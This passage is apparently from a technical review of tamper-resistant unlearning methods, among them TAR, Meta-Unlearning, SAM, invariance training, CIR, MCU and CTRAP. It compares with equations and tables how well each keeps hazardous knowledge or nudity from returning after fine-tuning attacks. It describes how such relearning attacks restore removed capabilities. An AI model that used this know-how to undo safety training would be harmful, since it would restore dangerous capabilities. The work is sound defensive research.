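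On biosecurity, the attacks undid an average of about 86% of RMU's original reduction in accuracy and 17% of TAR's. Some attacks did much better than this against TAR, as a later re-evaluation also found. Still, the large gap shows that simulating an attack can make erased knowledge considerably harder to recover.

TAR lowered accuracy on retained subjects by 10.6 percentage points on average. For biosecurity, the drop was 12.6 points, compared with 1.5 for RMU. A developer can reduce this drop by giving the tamper-resistance loss less weight. With $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ at 1 instead of 4, the biosecurity model scored 62.5% on retained subjects, a drop of 4.8 points, and 39.9% on WMDP after attack, 25 points below RMU. Raising the weight to 4 lowered retained accuracy by another 7.8 points and the WMDP score after attack by only 4.7, so the smaller weight looks better for most purposes.

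#### Harm at release

TAR's objective has no term for harm at the current parameters. It corresponds to ResAlign with β = 1, the setting at which ResAlign lost most of its protection. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore begin with a separate unlearning stage called Random Mapping. It resembles RMU, but it pushes the activations for each token of hazardous text towards that token's own random vector in every layer. They tested each stage alone on biosecurity.

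| Version | Retained subjects (%) | WMDP before attacks (%) | WMDP after attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| Simulated attacks only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Both | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

Random Mapping made the model safe on release but hardly protected it against later fine-tuning. Training against simulated attacks gave more protection but left the model unsafe on release. That model scored higher on biosecurity questions when released than after an adversary had tried to restore the knowledge, so its regained harm was about −12 points. It would look excellent on that measure, even though anyone could get the harmful knowledge from it without fine-tuning.

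The ablation also supports the suggestion that ResAlign failed at β = 1 because of difficulty minimising its objective, rather than a flaw in the objective itself. TAR also gave current harm no weight, yet the version trained only on simulated attacks had almost the same results as the full method. The comparison is loose, because the models and losses differ and because TAR measures some losses early in each run, close to the current parameters.

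#### Refusal, and fine-tuning for harmless purposes

Tamirisa and colleagues also tried to protect a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The outer loss rewarded the model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful reply after the attack. The improvement was much smaller. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against ordinary Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and TAR lowered the model's conversation quality score from 8.1 to 6.3. The researchers acknowledge that, unlike the entropy loss, this loss does not necessarily keep the adversary's loss flat. They also trained for only 100 outer steps instead of 750, which may also have contributed to the weaker result.

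Booster, another defence of refusal training from 2024, uses less computation by simulating only one step of harmful fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues criticise Booster and other work of the time for offering limited robustness or testing against only a few attacks.

TAR allows some harmless fine-tuning. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned the biosecurity model on economics texts, its accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its WMDP score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, after an attack that failed to restore hazardous knowledge, the model also did badly on retained subjects. It therefore resists attack partly by breaking when someone trains it on hazardous text. Tamirisa and colleagues regard this as the attacker's problem but concede that it could also affect an ordinary user whose data happens to include such text.

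### Making relearning damage the model

Gao and colleagues made this kind of breakage an explicit goal in Meta-Unlearning, which they circulated in 2024 and presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025. The method adds a "meta objective" to an existing unlearning loss for image generators. It simulates fine-tuning on pictures from the forget set and rewards the model for failing to learn them and for getting worse at related harmless pictures. For example, a model that starts to relearn nudity should become worse at drawing skin.

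Let $F$ be the model's denoising error on the harmful fine-tuning pictures and $B$ its error on harmless pictures from the retain set. Gao and colleagues minimise

$$L_{\text{meta}} = -F(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - \zeta\,[B(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - B(\theta)],$$

where ζ sets the weight on damage to harmless abilities. The bracket is the increase in harmless error caused by fine-tuning, and the minus sign makes that increase desirable.

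To see what this rewards, suppose that the simulated run is a single gradient step, so that $\theta_{\text{FT}} = \theta - \eta\nabla F$. For a small learning rate η, a first-order expansion gives

$$F(\theta_{\text{FT}}) \approx F - \eta\|\nabla F\|^2, \qquad B(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - B(\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla F^\top\nabla B.$$

Substituting both into the objective gives

$$L_{\text{meta}} \approx -F + \eta\|\nabla F\|^2 + \eta\zeta\,\nabla F^\top\nabla B.$$

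The term −F is ordinary gradient ascent on harmful pictures. The squared-gradient term penalises a steep slope, because each step of relearning achieves less on a gentler one. The last term is smallest when the harmful and harmless gradients point in opposite directions, so fine-tuning that lowers the harmful error raises the harmless one. For several small steps, Gao and colleagues use the same formula with a proportionally larger η.

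#### Why conflicting gradients might help

At a minimum of the current-state objective, its two gradients balance, so training that repairs ordinary ability also restores harm. The last term of the meta objective counters this by penalising alignment between the harmful and harmless gradients.

Opposed gradients should also protect the model against harmless fine-tuning, which Meta-Unlearning does not simulate. A step that lowers $B$ changes the harmful error $F$ by about $-\eta\nabla F^\top\nabla B$. When the gradients are opposed, their product is negative and this change is positive, so the model gets worse at harmful pictures as it improves on harmless ones. The argument holds only for small steps and for pictures that resemble the retain set.

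The two gradient terms partly work against each other, because a model with no harmful slope has nothing to trigger the damage. Let $s$ and $b$ be the lengths of the harmful and harmless gradients. When they point in exactly opposite directions, the two terms add up to

$$\eta(s^2 - \zeta s b),$$

which is lowest at $s = \zeta b/2$, not at zero. The objective therefore favours leaving some harmful slope as a kind of trap. The trap also requires $b$ to be above zero, so the model must still have room to improve on harmless pictures. At a true minimum of the harmless error, a small first step of relearning would do almost no damage.

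Gao and colleagues offer some evidence that the mechanism operates. During 100 steps of Meta-Unlearning, the normalised product of the two gradients tended to fall, but it fluctuated widely, and they trained only one cross-attention layer in this test. In another test, they fine-tuned an unlearned model on harmful pictures and asked it to draw a woman. After one step of fine-tuning, the picture had no human features. Human figures returned over the next 11 steps, though in poor quality, which suggests that the damage begins quickly and then partly wears off.

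#### Delay under harmful fine-tuning

The main experiment added the meta objective to several unlearning methods for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows the percentage of images that a detector classed as nude for each method, without and with the meta objective. The original model scored 97.2%. These figures are not comparable with ResAlign's IP because Gao and colleagues used different test images.

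| Method | Before fine-tuning | After 50 harmful steps | After 300 harmful steps | After 300 harmless steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, η = 1 | 6.3 / 0.0 | 19.0 / 8.5 | 34.5 / 26.1 | 14.8 / 4.2 |
| ESD, η = 3 | 3.5 / 0.0 | 26.8 / 3.5 | 33.8 / 26.8 | 6.3 / 2.8 |
| ESD, η = 3, all layers | 6.3 / 0.0 | 32.4 / 2.1 | 55.6 / 33.1 | 14.8 / 5.6 |
| SDD | 1.4 / 0.0 | 33.1 / 20.4 | 54.2 / 48.6 | 18.3 / 7.8 |
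| UCE | 16.9 / 1.4 | 36.6 / 24.7 | 36.6 / 25.4 | 26.8 / 4.2 |
| RECE | 4.9 / 4.2 | 16.2 / 7.0 | 22.5 / 13.4 | 7.8 / 5.6 |

The meta objective gave a lower score in every pair. The scores are all multiples of about 0.7, as they would be with 142 test images, so the smallest gaps amount to one or two images. The larger gaps are much harder to attribute to chance, especially since they are all in the same direction.

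The meta objective mainly delayed the return of harm under harmful fine-tuning. After 50 steps, the version of ESD that changes all layers had returned to 32.4% without the meta objective and 2.1% with it. After 300 steps, the scores were 55.6% and 33.1%. For some methods, much of the final difference came from a lower score before fine-tuning. With η at 1, ESD regained 28 points without the meta objective and 26 with it, and UCE regained slightly more with it than without.

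The choice of unlearning method also mattered a great deal. After 300 harmful steps, RECE without the meta objective scored 22.5%, lower than any other method scored with it. Simulating an attack can therefore improve a method and still leave it less resistant than another method that doesn't simulate one.

Harmless fine-tuning restored less nudity, and in this case the meta objective usually reduced the rise as well as the starting level. Nudity rose by about 10 points for UCE without the meta objective and 3 with it. Opposed gradients should have this effect, but a smaller harmful slope could also produce it.

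The meta objective did little harm to image quality before fine-tuning. FID rose from 17.59 to 19.20 for UCE and from 16.01 to 16.98 for ordinary ESD, but improved from 21.38 to 18.54 for the version of ESD that changes all layers. Example pictures suggest that the models draw normally after harmless fine-tuning, so the objective does not seem to break them for every user. Adversarial prompts still defeated RECE 62.7% of the time with the meta objective, compared with 64.8% without it.

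#### Comparison with ResAlign

Li and colleagues themselves ran the comparison in which Meta-Unlearning and IMMA ended with roughly twice ResAlign's IP after fine-tuning on DiffusionDB. IMMA also uses an inner and an outer loop, but it is meant to stop people from teaching an image model particular concepts without permission, such as another person's likeness. Li and colleagues adapted it to unlearning for their test.

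They suggest that both rivals do worse because they simulate fine-tuning with fixed data and a fixed configuration. This is plausible, because varied data made the largest difference in ResAlign's ablation. But the test also favoured ResAlign. It used only harmless pictures, whereas Meta-Unlearning simulates harmful fine-tuning, and ResAlign drew some of its simulated data from prompts in DiffusionDB. A fairer comparison would include fine-tuning on the forget set and be run by a group that developed none of the three methods.

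### Two loops without a simulated attack

A bilevel objective, in which one optimisation problem sits inside another, does not necessarily account for later fine-tuning. In *BLADE* (August 2026), Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee describe an unlearning method for language models that they call bilevel. They report that it resists several kinds of prompting attack but weakens when an adversary fine-tunes the model on the forgotten data.

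BLADE's inner loop takes three training steps on the retain set to repair the model's ordinary abilities. The outer loop then takes one forgetting step, with a penalty that grows whenever the loss on the retain set exceeds a limit. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues chose this order because several forgetting steps in a row can damage a model beyond repair. When they put forgetting in the inner loop instead, the overall score on a test of forgetting Harry Potter books fell from 0.823 to 0.506.

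BLADE's objective resembles ResAlign's because it measures forgetting at the parameters reached after the inner loop has trained on harmless data, but the algorithms differ. ResAlign trains a temporary copy, measures the harm there and uses the result to adjust the original. BLADE keeps the repaired parameters and takes its forgetting step from them, so in effect it alternates between two kinds of training on the same model. It does not adjust the starting point to reduce harm after a later run. Removing the inner loop lowered the score on the Harry Potter test only from 0.823 to 0.819.

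BLADE and TAR both raise the entropy of the model's predictions on the text to be forgotten, which makes the comparison between them useful. For each token, BLADE's forget loss is

$$\max(0,\; 0.7\log V - H).$$

Once a token's entropy reaches 70% of its maximum, its loss is zero and it no longer affects training. This limits damage to other abilities, but the loss measures entropy only at the current parameters. TAR measures entropy after a simulated attack and keeps training while the attack can still lower it. This suggests that TAR's resistance comes from measuring entropy after the attack, not just from using an entropy loss.

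The models, the data and the strength of the forgetting all differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also tested relearning only on a small scale, with one random seed. Still, their own explanation is similar. They say BLADE moves the model just far enough to remove traces of the forgotten data and leaves no safety margin. They propose adding an adversarial objective to the outer loop, which would bring the method closer to TAR.

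BLADE also keeps its changes in LoRA adapters, separate from the original weights. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count this as an advantage because a developer can switch the adapters off to recover the original model. If the developer published the adapters separately, any user could do the same without fine-tuning, so a developer releasing the model publicly would at least need to merge them into the weights.

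## The case for robust unlearning without simulated fine-tuning

A developer can want low harm after fine-tuning but still decide against simulating fine-tuning, and one reason is the training time. Wang and colleagues, whose invariance training doesn't use simulation, measured 7,442 minutes of training for TAR and 15 for NPO. They attribute TAR's training time to unrolling, but TAR avoids unrolling, so most of the time probably comes from running a long attack for every update.

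The other objection is that simulating fine-tuning may protect a model only against runs similar to the simulated ones. ResAlign's results give this some support, since without varied data it left more harm after fine-tuning than ESD, which doesn't simulate fine-tuning. If some general property of a model made it resist fine-tuning, the developer would not have to guess how users will fine-tune it.

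### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is an older technique that trains a model to have a low loss at nearby parameters as well as its own. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, apply it to the forget loss $\ell_f$, which is low when the model does badly on the forget set. They solve

$$\min_\theta \left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \rho} \ell_f(\theta + \delta) + \lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)\right],$$

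where δ is a change to the parameters, ρ its greatest permitted length, $\ell_r$ the loss on the retain set and λ a weight. The inner maximisation looks for the place within distance ρ where the model has forgotten least, and the outer minimisation improves forgetting there.

Nobody can search the whole ball around θ. But over a short distance the loss is almost a straight slope, so the worst change points directly uphill:

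$$\delta^* = \rho\,\frac{\nabla \ell_f(\theta)}{\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|_2}.$$

Each update therefore computes the forget gradient, moves a distance ρ along it, computes the gradient again and applies this second gradient to the original parameters. The extra cost is one gradient per update. Substituting δ* into the forget loss gives

$$\ell_f(\theta + \delta^*) \approx \ell_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla \ell_f(\theta)\|_2.$$

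SAM thus penalises a steep slope, which the average curvature in ResAlign's Proposition 1 does not measure. It does not necessarily drive curvature along the slope to zero, contrary to what Fan and colleagues argue, because at the minimum the curvature term only has to balance the other gradients. Their plots show a smoother loss around the SAM models, but only along two random directions.

SAM in effect simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and omits the rest of the run. Raising the forget loss is the same as relearning the forget set, so δ* is a harmful fine-tuning step with its length fixed at ρ. SAM then applies the gradient from the end of that step to the original parameters, which is the first-order approximation. Meta-Unlearning's objective contains a very similar penalty, but uses the gradient's squared length instead of its length.

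The step is also tiny, with ρ set to 0.01 by Fan and colleagues. One Adam step at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ can change each parameter by about $10^{-6}$, which moves a model with seven billion parameters a distance of about 0.08. A user could therefore leave the ball of radius ρ in a single step, so SAM helps only if the benefit extends well beyond the region its objective covers.

Unlearning can resist fine-tuning to some extent without simulating it. Fan and colleagues unlearned biosecurity knowledge in Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on a few texts from the forget set. The table gives accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scores about 64% and guessing scores 25%. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

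| Method | Before (%) | 20 texts, one pass (%) | 20 texts, three passes (%) | 60 texts, one pass (%) | MMLU before (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 | 44 |
| NPO + SAM | 26 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 42 |
| GradDiff | 27 | 55 | 64 | 64 | 43 |
| GradDiff + SAM | 28 | 35 | 47 | 56 | 46 |
| RMU | 34 | 61 | 64 | 64 | 57 |
| RMU + SAM | 34 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 57 |

Adding SAM to NPO nearly stops an attack that uses 20 texts. But an attack with 60 texts undoes about three quarters of the unlearning, so SAM mostly just delays a moderately persistent adversary. One pass over 60 different texts also undoes more of the unlearning than three passes over 20, although the amount of training is the same.

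SAM helps RMU very little. Fan and colleagues attribute this to RMU changing only layers 5 to 7 of the model's 32, whereas relearning can change all of them. When they extended SAM's search from those three layers to layers 1 to 7, resistance to relearning improved.

They also tried averaging the forget loss over random parameter changes, which is close to the assumption behind Proposition 1. After three passes over 20 texts, this version of NPO scored 58%, against 41% with SAM. Relearning seems to move the parameters in a particular direction, and protecting against changes in that direction works better than lowering average curvature. The random version used only three samples per update, though, so averaging over more might do better. SAM also protected NPO better against fine-tuning on unrelated text and against prompts designed to bypass the unlearning.

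### Invariance training

Wang and colleagues borrow from invariant risk minimisation, a method for training one model whose final predictor is optimal in several environments at once. They treat each fine-tuning dataset $D_i$ as an environment and minimise

$$\ell_u(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i \left(\left.\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\ell_i(w \circ \theta;\, D_i)\right|_{w=1}\right)^2.$$

Here $\ell_u$ is an existing unlearning objective such as NPO or RMU, $\ell_i$ is the ordinary training loss on $D_i$, and $w$ is a single number that multiplies the model's output. The penalty applies to the loss on the fine-tuning task and does not involve the forget set. It is zero when scaling the output slightly up or down would not improve performance on the task.

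The reasoning is that if a model is already at a stationary point for a task, training on the task will not move it, and what it has forgotten will stay forgotten. The penalty checks only a small part of this. In the standard version, $w$ multiplies the scores $z_v$ that a language model converts into token probabilities $p_v$. If $y$ is the correct token, the derivative is

$$\sum_v p_v z_v - z_y.$$

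This averages zero whenever the model's confidence is about right, for example when it is 70% sure of answers that are correct 70% of the time. A model can meet that condition while its loss still slopes steeply in billions of other directions. Models trained with the penalty still change under fine-tuning, since they learn the new tasks about as well as models trained without it, so any protection can't come from preventing the model from changing.

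The developer needs one dataset besides the forget and retain sets. Wang and colleagues normally use GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding AGNews and WinoGrande, a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, did not improve the results further. Using the forget set as the extra dataset worked less well, probably because the penalty then conflicts with the unlearning.

The table shows how an RMU model trained with the GSM8K penalty performed on five tasks the penalty did not cover. Before fine-tuning, both versions scored 32% on WMDP biology.

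| Fine-tuning task | RMU (%) | RMU + invariance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AGNews (topics of news articles) | 58 | 33 |
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 58 | 38 |
| WinoGrande (pronoun reference) | 58 | 33 |
| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 59 | 35 |
| QQP (whether two questions mean the same) | 59 | 34 |

This is impressive protection to get from one dataset of mathematics problems. The gain for NPO was smaller, and NPO had also forgotten less to begin with. Each figure averages three points during fine-tuning, so some recovery near the end may not show. All five tasks involve choosing among a few labels, which makes them more alike than their subjects suggest. Fine-tuning on long conversations would be a harder test of whether the protection generalises.

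Invariance training also protects better against reproducing text than against answering questions about it. In a test on BBC news articles, fine-tuning on WinoGrande brought NPO's score for reproducing the text back to 57.3, close to the original model's 58.4, while the model with invariance training scored zero. On questions about the same articles, the model with invariance training still scored 48.7, compared with 65.0 for NPO.

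Wang and colleagues explain the method by comparing the directions in which unlearning and later fine-tuning moved the parameters. For NPO, the cosine of the angle between the two directions was −0.41, so fine-tuning partly reversed the change made by unlearning. With invariance training it was 0.09, so the directions were nearly perpendicular. This measurement describes the improvement well but does not show how a penalty on one scaling factor produces it. NPO's figure is strong evidence against treating fine-tuning as a random shift, since two random directions among billions of parameters would have a cosine very close to zero.

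### Collapse of irrelevant representations

Another approach starts with the damage that unlearning does to knowledge it should leave alone. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, computed the parameter changes that would make a small Llama model forget that Paris is the capital of France. The same changes had 84% as strong an effect on the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Both facts rely on internal activity that represents capitals, countries and the form of the sentence. Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely by damaging these shared representations, and training on other facts then repairs them. Yoon and colleagues similarly traced relearning to stock phrases in the forget set.

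In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang found that forgetting generally survived an attack if it happened before the loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%. An attack could reverse most of the later forgetting. They found the 0.1% limit by trial and error, so it may differ for other models, but the pattern fits their explanation.

CIR is designed to avoid changing the shared representations. It trains only the MLP modules, the parts of each layer that seem to store most factual knowledge. An ordinary update to such a module multiplies its input activations by the gradients at its output. CIR first uses principal component analysis to find the perpendicular directions along which these activations and gradients vary most across the forget set. It removes the average and the leading components (24 for activations, 36 for gradients), then computes the update from what remains. For the biology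 facts, this took about five minutes on one A100.

Sondej and Yang co-wrote MUDMAN, an unlearning method that simulates an attacker, three months before CIR, which does not simulate one. CIR's rationale concerns the damage done by unlearning, not the compute needed for simulation. But if that rationale is right, simulating an attacker matters less, because CIR leaves little damaged shared knowledge for fine-tuning to repair.

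Sondej and Yang report that, after an attack, CIR had reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best baseline on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity. These ratios are so large mainly because the two baselines, GradDiff and Circuit Breakers, had almost no lasting effect.

CIR has a narrower purpose than ResAlign. It treats common representations as irrelevant, which suits removing specific facts. Sondej and Yang acknowledge that this will not work for tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations may be common throughout the training text. Removing nudity from an image generator may pose the same problem. The developer must also write out the facts to remove, and covering biosecurity fully would take far more than the 144 questions in Sondej and Yang's biology set.

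### Minor-component unlearning

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied principal component analysis to the MLP activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set to study how easily fine-tuning restores each component. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variance, and ordinary unlearning changed the activations mainly along them. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of these changes but a much smaller share of the changes along minor components.

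Their analysis predicts that after $T$ relearning steps, the share of the change restored along component $k$ is about

$$1 - \exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T),$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $c$ a positive constant. Suppose that $c\sigma_k^2$ is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one. After 50 steps, relearning has restored 99% of the change along the first and 5% along the second. The minor component would need 5,000 steps to recover as fully.

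This difference has two causes. Each example gives a strong training signal where activations vary a great deal. Related texts also share the dominant components, so the signals from different examples add up, whereas minor components reflect details of individual texts, and their signals tend to cancel. The formula assumes that training changes the model only slightly and that the attacker's text has the same dominant components as the forget set. The cancellation should be weaker if the attacker trains on the forgotten facts themselves, because the training data then contains the relevant details.

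Minor-component unlearning (MCU) removes the average direction and the leading components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so only changes in the remaining directions lower the loss. CIR filters the parameter updates instead, and a developer can use both. Xiao and colleagues add MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a loss from the CIR work that trains each module's output to be at right angles to its original value.

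They then unlearned a whole set of facts, fine-tuned the model on 80% of them and tested it on the other 20%. This attack did not train the model directly on the tested answers. The Years dataset contains twentieth-century events and their dates. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

| Method | WMDP-Cyber (%) | WMDP-Bio (%) | Years (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
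| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0 → 50.5 | 27.9 → 47.6 | 30.7 → 37.4 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7 → 43.3 | 32.2 → 39.5 | 31.7 → 33.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
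| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

With MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU combined, the model's accuracy ended within about seven points of random guessing on all three sets, and its MMLU score stayed within 1.3 points of the original model's. Most of the protection came from CIR. Without CIR, MCU lowered accuracy after the attack by less than four points in five of six comparisons, a smaller effect than the theory would suggest. Xiao and colleagues concede that a loss restricted to minor components can still produce parameter changes that affect the dominant ones, which may be why MCU works better when CIR also filters the updates.

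A control experiment gives better support to the theory. Xiao and colleagues started from MLP Breaking with CIR and removed different sets of directions from the loss. Accuracy on WMDP-Cyber after the attack was 31.6% when they removed the 32 leading directions, compared with 36.9% for the next 32, 37.6% for 32 random ones and 37.2% when they removed none. The leading directions therefore matter. The benefit of MCU over CIR alone also persists when both start from the same accuracy.

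### Different assumptions about fine-tuning

SAM trains the model to withstand the very small parameter change that most worsens the forget loss. Invariance training protects against the changes caused by fine-tuning on ordinary tasks, using one dataset to represent them all. CIR and MCU don't limit how the parameters may move, and assume that relearning mainly restores the components that related texts share. ResAlign and TAR use the parameter changes from actual training runs.

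CIR and ResAlign are more similar than they may seem. Xiao and colleagues interpret CIR as moving forgetting into directions where the relearning loss has little curvature. Relearning undoes changes in these directions slowly, which is also why ResAlign's hypergradient steers updates towards them. CIR estimates the directions from statistics of the forget set. If the estimate is good, a developer gets much of the information that simulated fine-tuning would provide without having to run it.

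A defender of simulation can reply that a general penalty may guard against parameter changes that nobody makes and miss those that people do make. SAM is an example of the first problem. In a test on Harry Potter books, Fan and colleagues increased ρ, the radius of the ball of parameter changes that SAM guards against, from 0.01 to 0.1. The score for reproducing the books after relearning fell only from 58.4 to 53.0, but the score on knowledge the model should have kept fell by about a third, from 35.5 to 23.9.

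RMU with SAM failed in the opposite way, because the penalty covered only a few early layers and relearning could use the other layers. Invariance training also protects less well against kinds of fine-tuning it doesn't prepare for. The RMU model that stayed at about 35% after fine-tuning on harmless tasks reached 46% after one pass over 60 texts from the forget set.

A penalty computed on mathematics problems also protected against fine-tuning on five other harmless tasks, so a developer need not foresee every dataset. Simulated runs also omit much of what users do. But the objection about computing time applies more to TAR than to simulation in general. ResAlign took about four times as long as ESD, while invariance training took nearly eight times as long as NPO, the method it builds on (118 minutes against 15).

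### Direct comparisons

The only direct test against a simulation method in these four papers compares invariance training with TAR. Wang and colleagues applied each to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then fine-tuned the resulting models on six harmless tasks, including GSM8K. Average WMDP accuracy was 30% for both methods, compared with 39% for NPO alone, and invariance training took about one sixty-third of TAR's time. This is a strong argument for invariance training if a developer is worried only about harmless fine-tuning. But TAR is meant to resist people who train on hazardous text, and the comparison did not include that kind of training.

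Wang and colleagues compared invariance training with SAM on hazardous text. After fine-tuning on 60 texts from the forget set, RMU scored 46% with invariance training and 40% with SAM, which makes SAM the better defence for RMU. However, Fan and colleagues report 60% for RMU with SAM after what appears to be the same attack on the same model, which would make SAM clearly worse than invariance training. RMU alone scored 64% in both papers. The discrepancy is surprising because the papers share three authors.

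Xiao and colleagues compared SAM, CIR and MCU, and concluded that SAM brings limited and inconsistent gains. This understates how well SAM did in some of their tests. When added to MLP Breaking and CIR, SAM gave a lower WMDP-Cyber score after the attack than MCU did (28.5% against 31.6%). When added to RMU and CIR, SAM also did better than MCU on WMDP-Bio (33.0% against 39.5%), though its MMLU score was about six points lower. For MLP Breaking with SAM but without CIR, the WMDP-Cyber and Years figures are all identical, so one set is probably a copying error.

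None of the four papers compares SAM, CIR or MCU with a method that simulates fine-tuning, and none compares invariance training with CIR or MCU. All their experiments use language models, so they also don't compare any method with ResAlign on image generators. The most useful missing experiment would use TAR and the combination of CIR and MCU to unlearn the same facts from the same model, then fine-tune both resulting models on harmless tasks and on hazardous text.

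## The case that only missing knowledge is safe

ResAlign, TAR, SAM and CIR all start from a model that has already learned the harmful material, and are meant to keep the model from regaining it. Some researchers doubt that this can work. They think unlearning only hides knowledge or slows its return, even when it simulates fine-tuning, so a model is safe only if it lacks the knowledge altogether.

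Two arguments lead towards the view that only missing knowledge is safe. The first is that an unlearned model keeps its harmful knowledge in a form that further training quickly uncovers. Removing the knowledge completely would solve that problem. The second is that a capable model can learn a harmful task from a few examples, whatever it has forgotten. In that case, even a model that never had the knowledge would be unsafe.

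### General adaptability

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CTRAP* that unlearning removes or suppresses particular knowledge but leaves a language model's reasoning, general knowledge and capacity to learn almost intact. Someone who fine-tunes the model on harmful examples can use those abilities, so the model doesn't have to recover the knowledge that unlearning targeted.

They tested two unlearning methods, NPO and RepNoise, on Llama-2-7B. RepNoise pushes the model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. They fine-tuned the protected models on 500 harmful samples and tested them on 500 harmful prompts not in the training data. At first, both models gave fewer harmful replies than an undefended model, and their losses on harmful examples were higher. But the losses fell just as quickly as the undefended model's, and after about 400 steps the protection had mostly gone.

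This is good evidence that the two methods fail under harmful fine-tuning, but it doesn't show why. The undefended model had all its original knowledge, so a model with hidden knowledge would also catch up with it. The 500 training samples are unlikely to have contained the answers to 500 other prompts, so most of the content of the harmful replies must have come from knowledge the model already had, and fine-tuning mainly restored the tendency to give it. To separate the two explanations, Yi and colleagues would have needed a third model that had never seen the harmful material.

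### A model that collapses

If general ability is what an adversary exploits, one response is to take it away. Yi and colleagues train a model to work normally until someone fine-tunes it on harmful data, and then to lose its command of language altogether. Their method, the collapse trap (CTRAP), minimises

$$\ell(\theta; D_{\text{align}}) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha\nabla\ell(\theta; D_{\text{harm}});\; D_{\text{general}}\big).$$

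The first term is the usual loss on safe and helpful replies. The second is the collapse loss of the model after one simulated step of size α on harmful data. This loss is the average of −log $p(e)$ over ordinary dialogue, where $p(e)$ is the probability of one fixed token, such as the word "error". It is lowest when the model outputs that token whatever the context.

CTRAP therefore also optimises for how the model behaves after fine-tuning, which it simulates with a single step. It targets all of the model's abilities, whereas Meta-Unlearning targets only those related to the erased concept.

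The table shows the percentage of harmful replies from Gemma2-9B, another language model, after fine-tuning on purely harmful data. Each run made 20 passes over its data in batches of ten, so the number of steps rose from 200 to 1,000 as the number of samples increased.

| Harmful samples | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 7.1 | 22.6 | 43.8 | 58.2 | 65.5 |
| NPO | 1.2 | 13.9 | 33.9 | 50.1 | 61.0 |
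| CTRAP | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 11.3 |

NPO's protection had almost disappeared by 500 samples, while CTRAP's was still strong. CTRAP also barely affected harmless fine-tuning. Across three models, average accuracy was 93.7% on film reviews (93.0% without CTRAP), 84.9% on news topics (85.6% without) and 40.7% on school mathematics (the same without). The safety training took 2.8 times as long.

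The result is less secure than it looks in the table. CTRAP's rate of harmful replies was rising when the test stopped, and the method depends on a well-chosen step size, α. In one test with 100 harmful samples, 2.2% of replies were harmful with α at 0.1, but 8.4% were at 0.05 and 10.8% at 0.5. Yi and colleagues also assume that a company runs the fine-tuning and the adversary supplies only the data. Someone with the weights could change the learning rate or train on ordinary text to repair the collapsed model.

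Yi and colleagues report that the collapse loss rises sharply during harmful fine-tuning, and they take this as evidence that the trap worked. But by their own formula, the loss should fall as the model collapses. Their example replies do show a collapsed model, repeating "error" over and over, so they may have plotted a different quantity.

### Fine-tuning on explicit pictures

Li and colleagues, who developed ResAlign, accept much of the argument from adaptability. They write that perfect resilience to harmful data is difficult "if not impossible", because an adversary can treat the unwanted behaviour as a new task and diffusion models are good at learning new subjects from a few pictures.

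Each unlearned model was fine-tuned on versions of DreamBench++ and DiffusionDB in which between 0% and 100% of the pictures had been replaced with sexually explicit ones. The inappropriate rate rose with the proportion of explicit pictures for every method. Most of the older methods approached the original Stable Diffusion's rate once 20% or more of the data was explicit. ResAlign's rate stayed clearly lower at every proportion.

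In a related test, however, the ResAlign model still regained much of the harm. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on explicit pictures alone and added a term to the loss that pushed the parameters away from their starting point. The IP rose from 0.0014 to about 0.24, compared with 0.36 for the original Stable Diffusion, so fine-tuning undid about two thirds of the reduction. Li and colleagues say the extra term made little difference, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning on explicit pictures would raise the IP by a similar amount.

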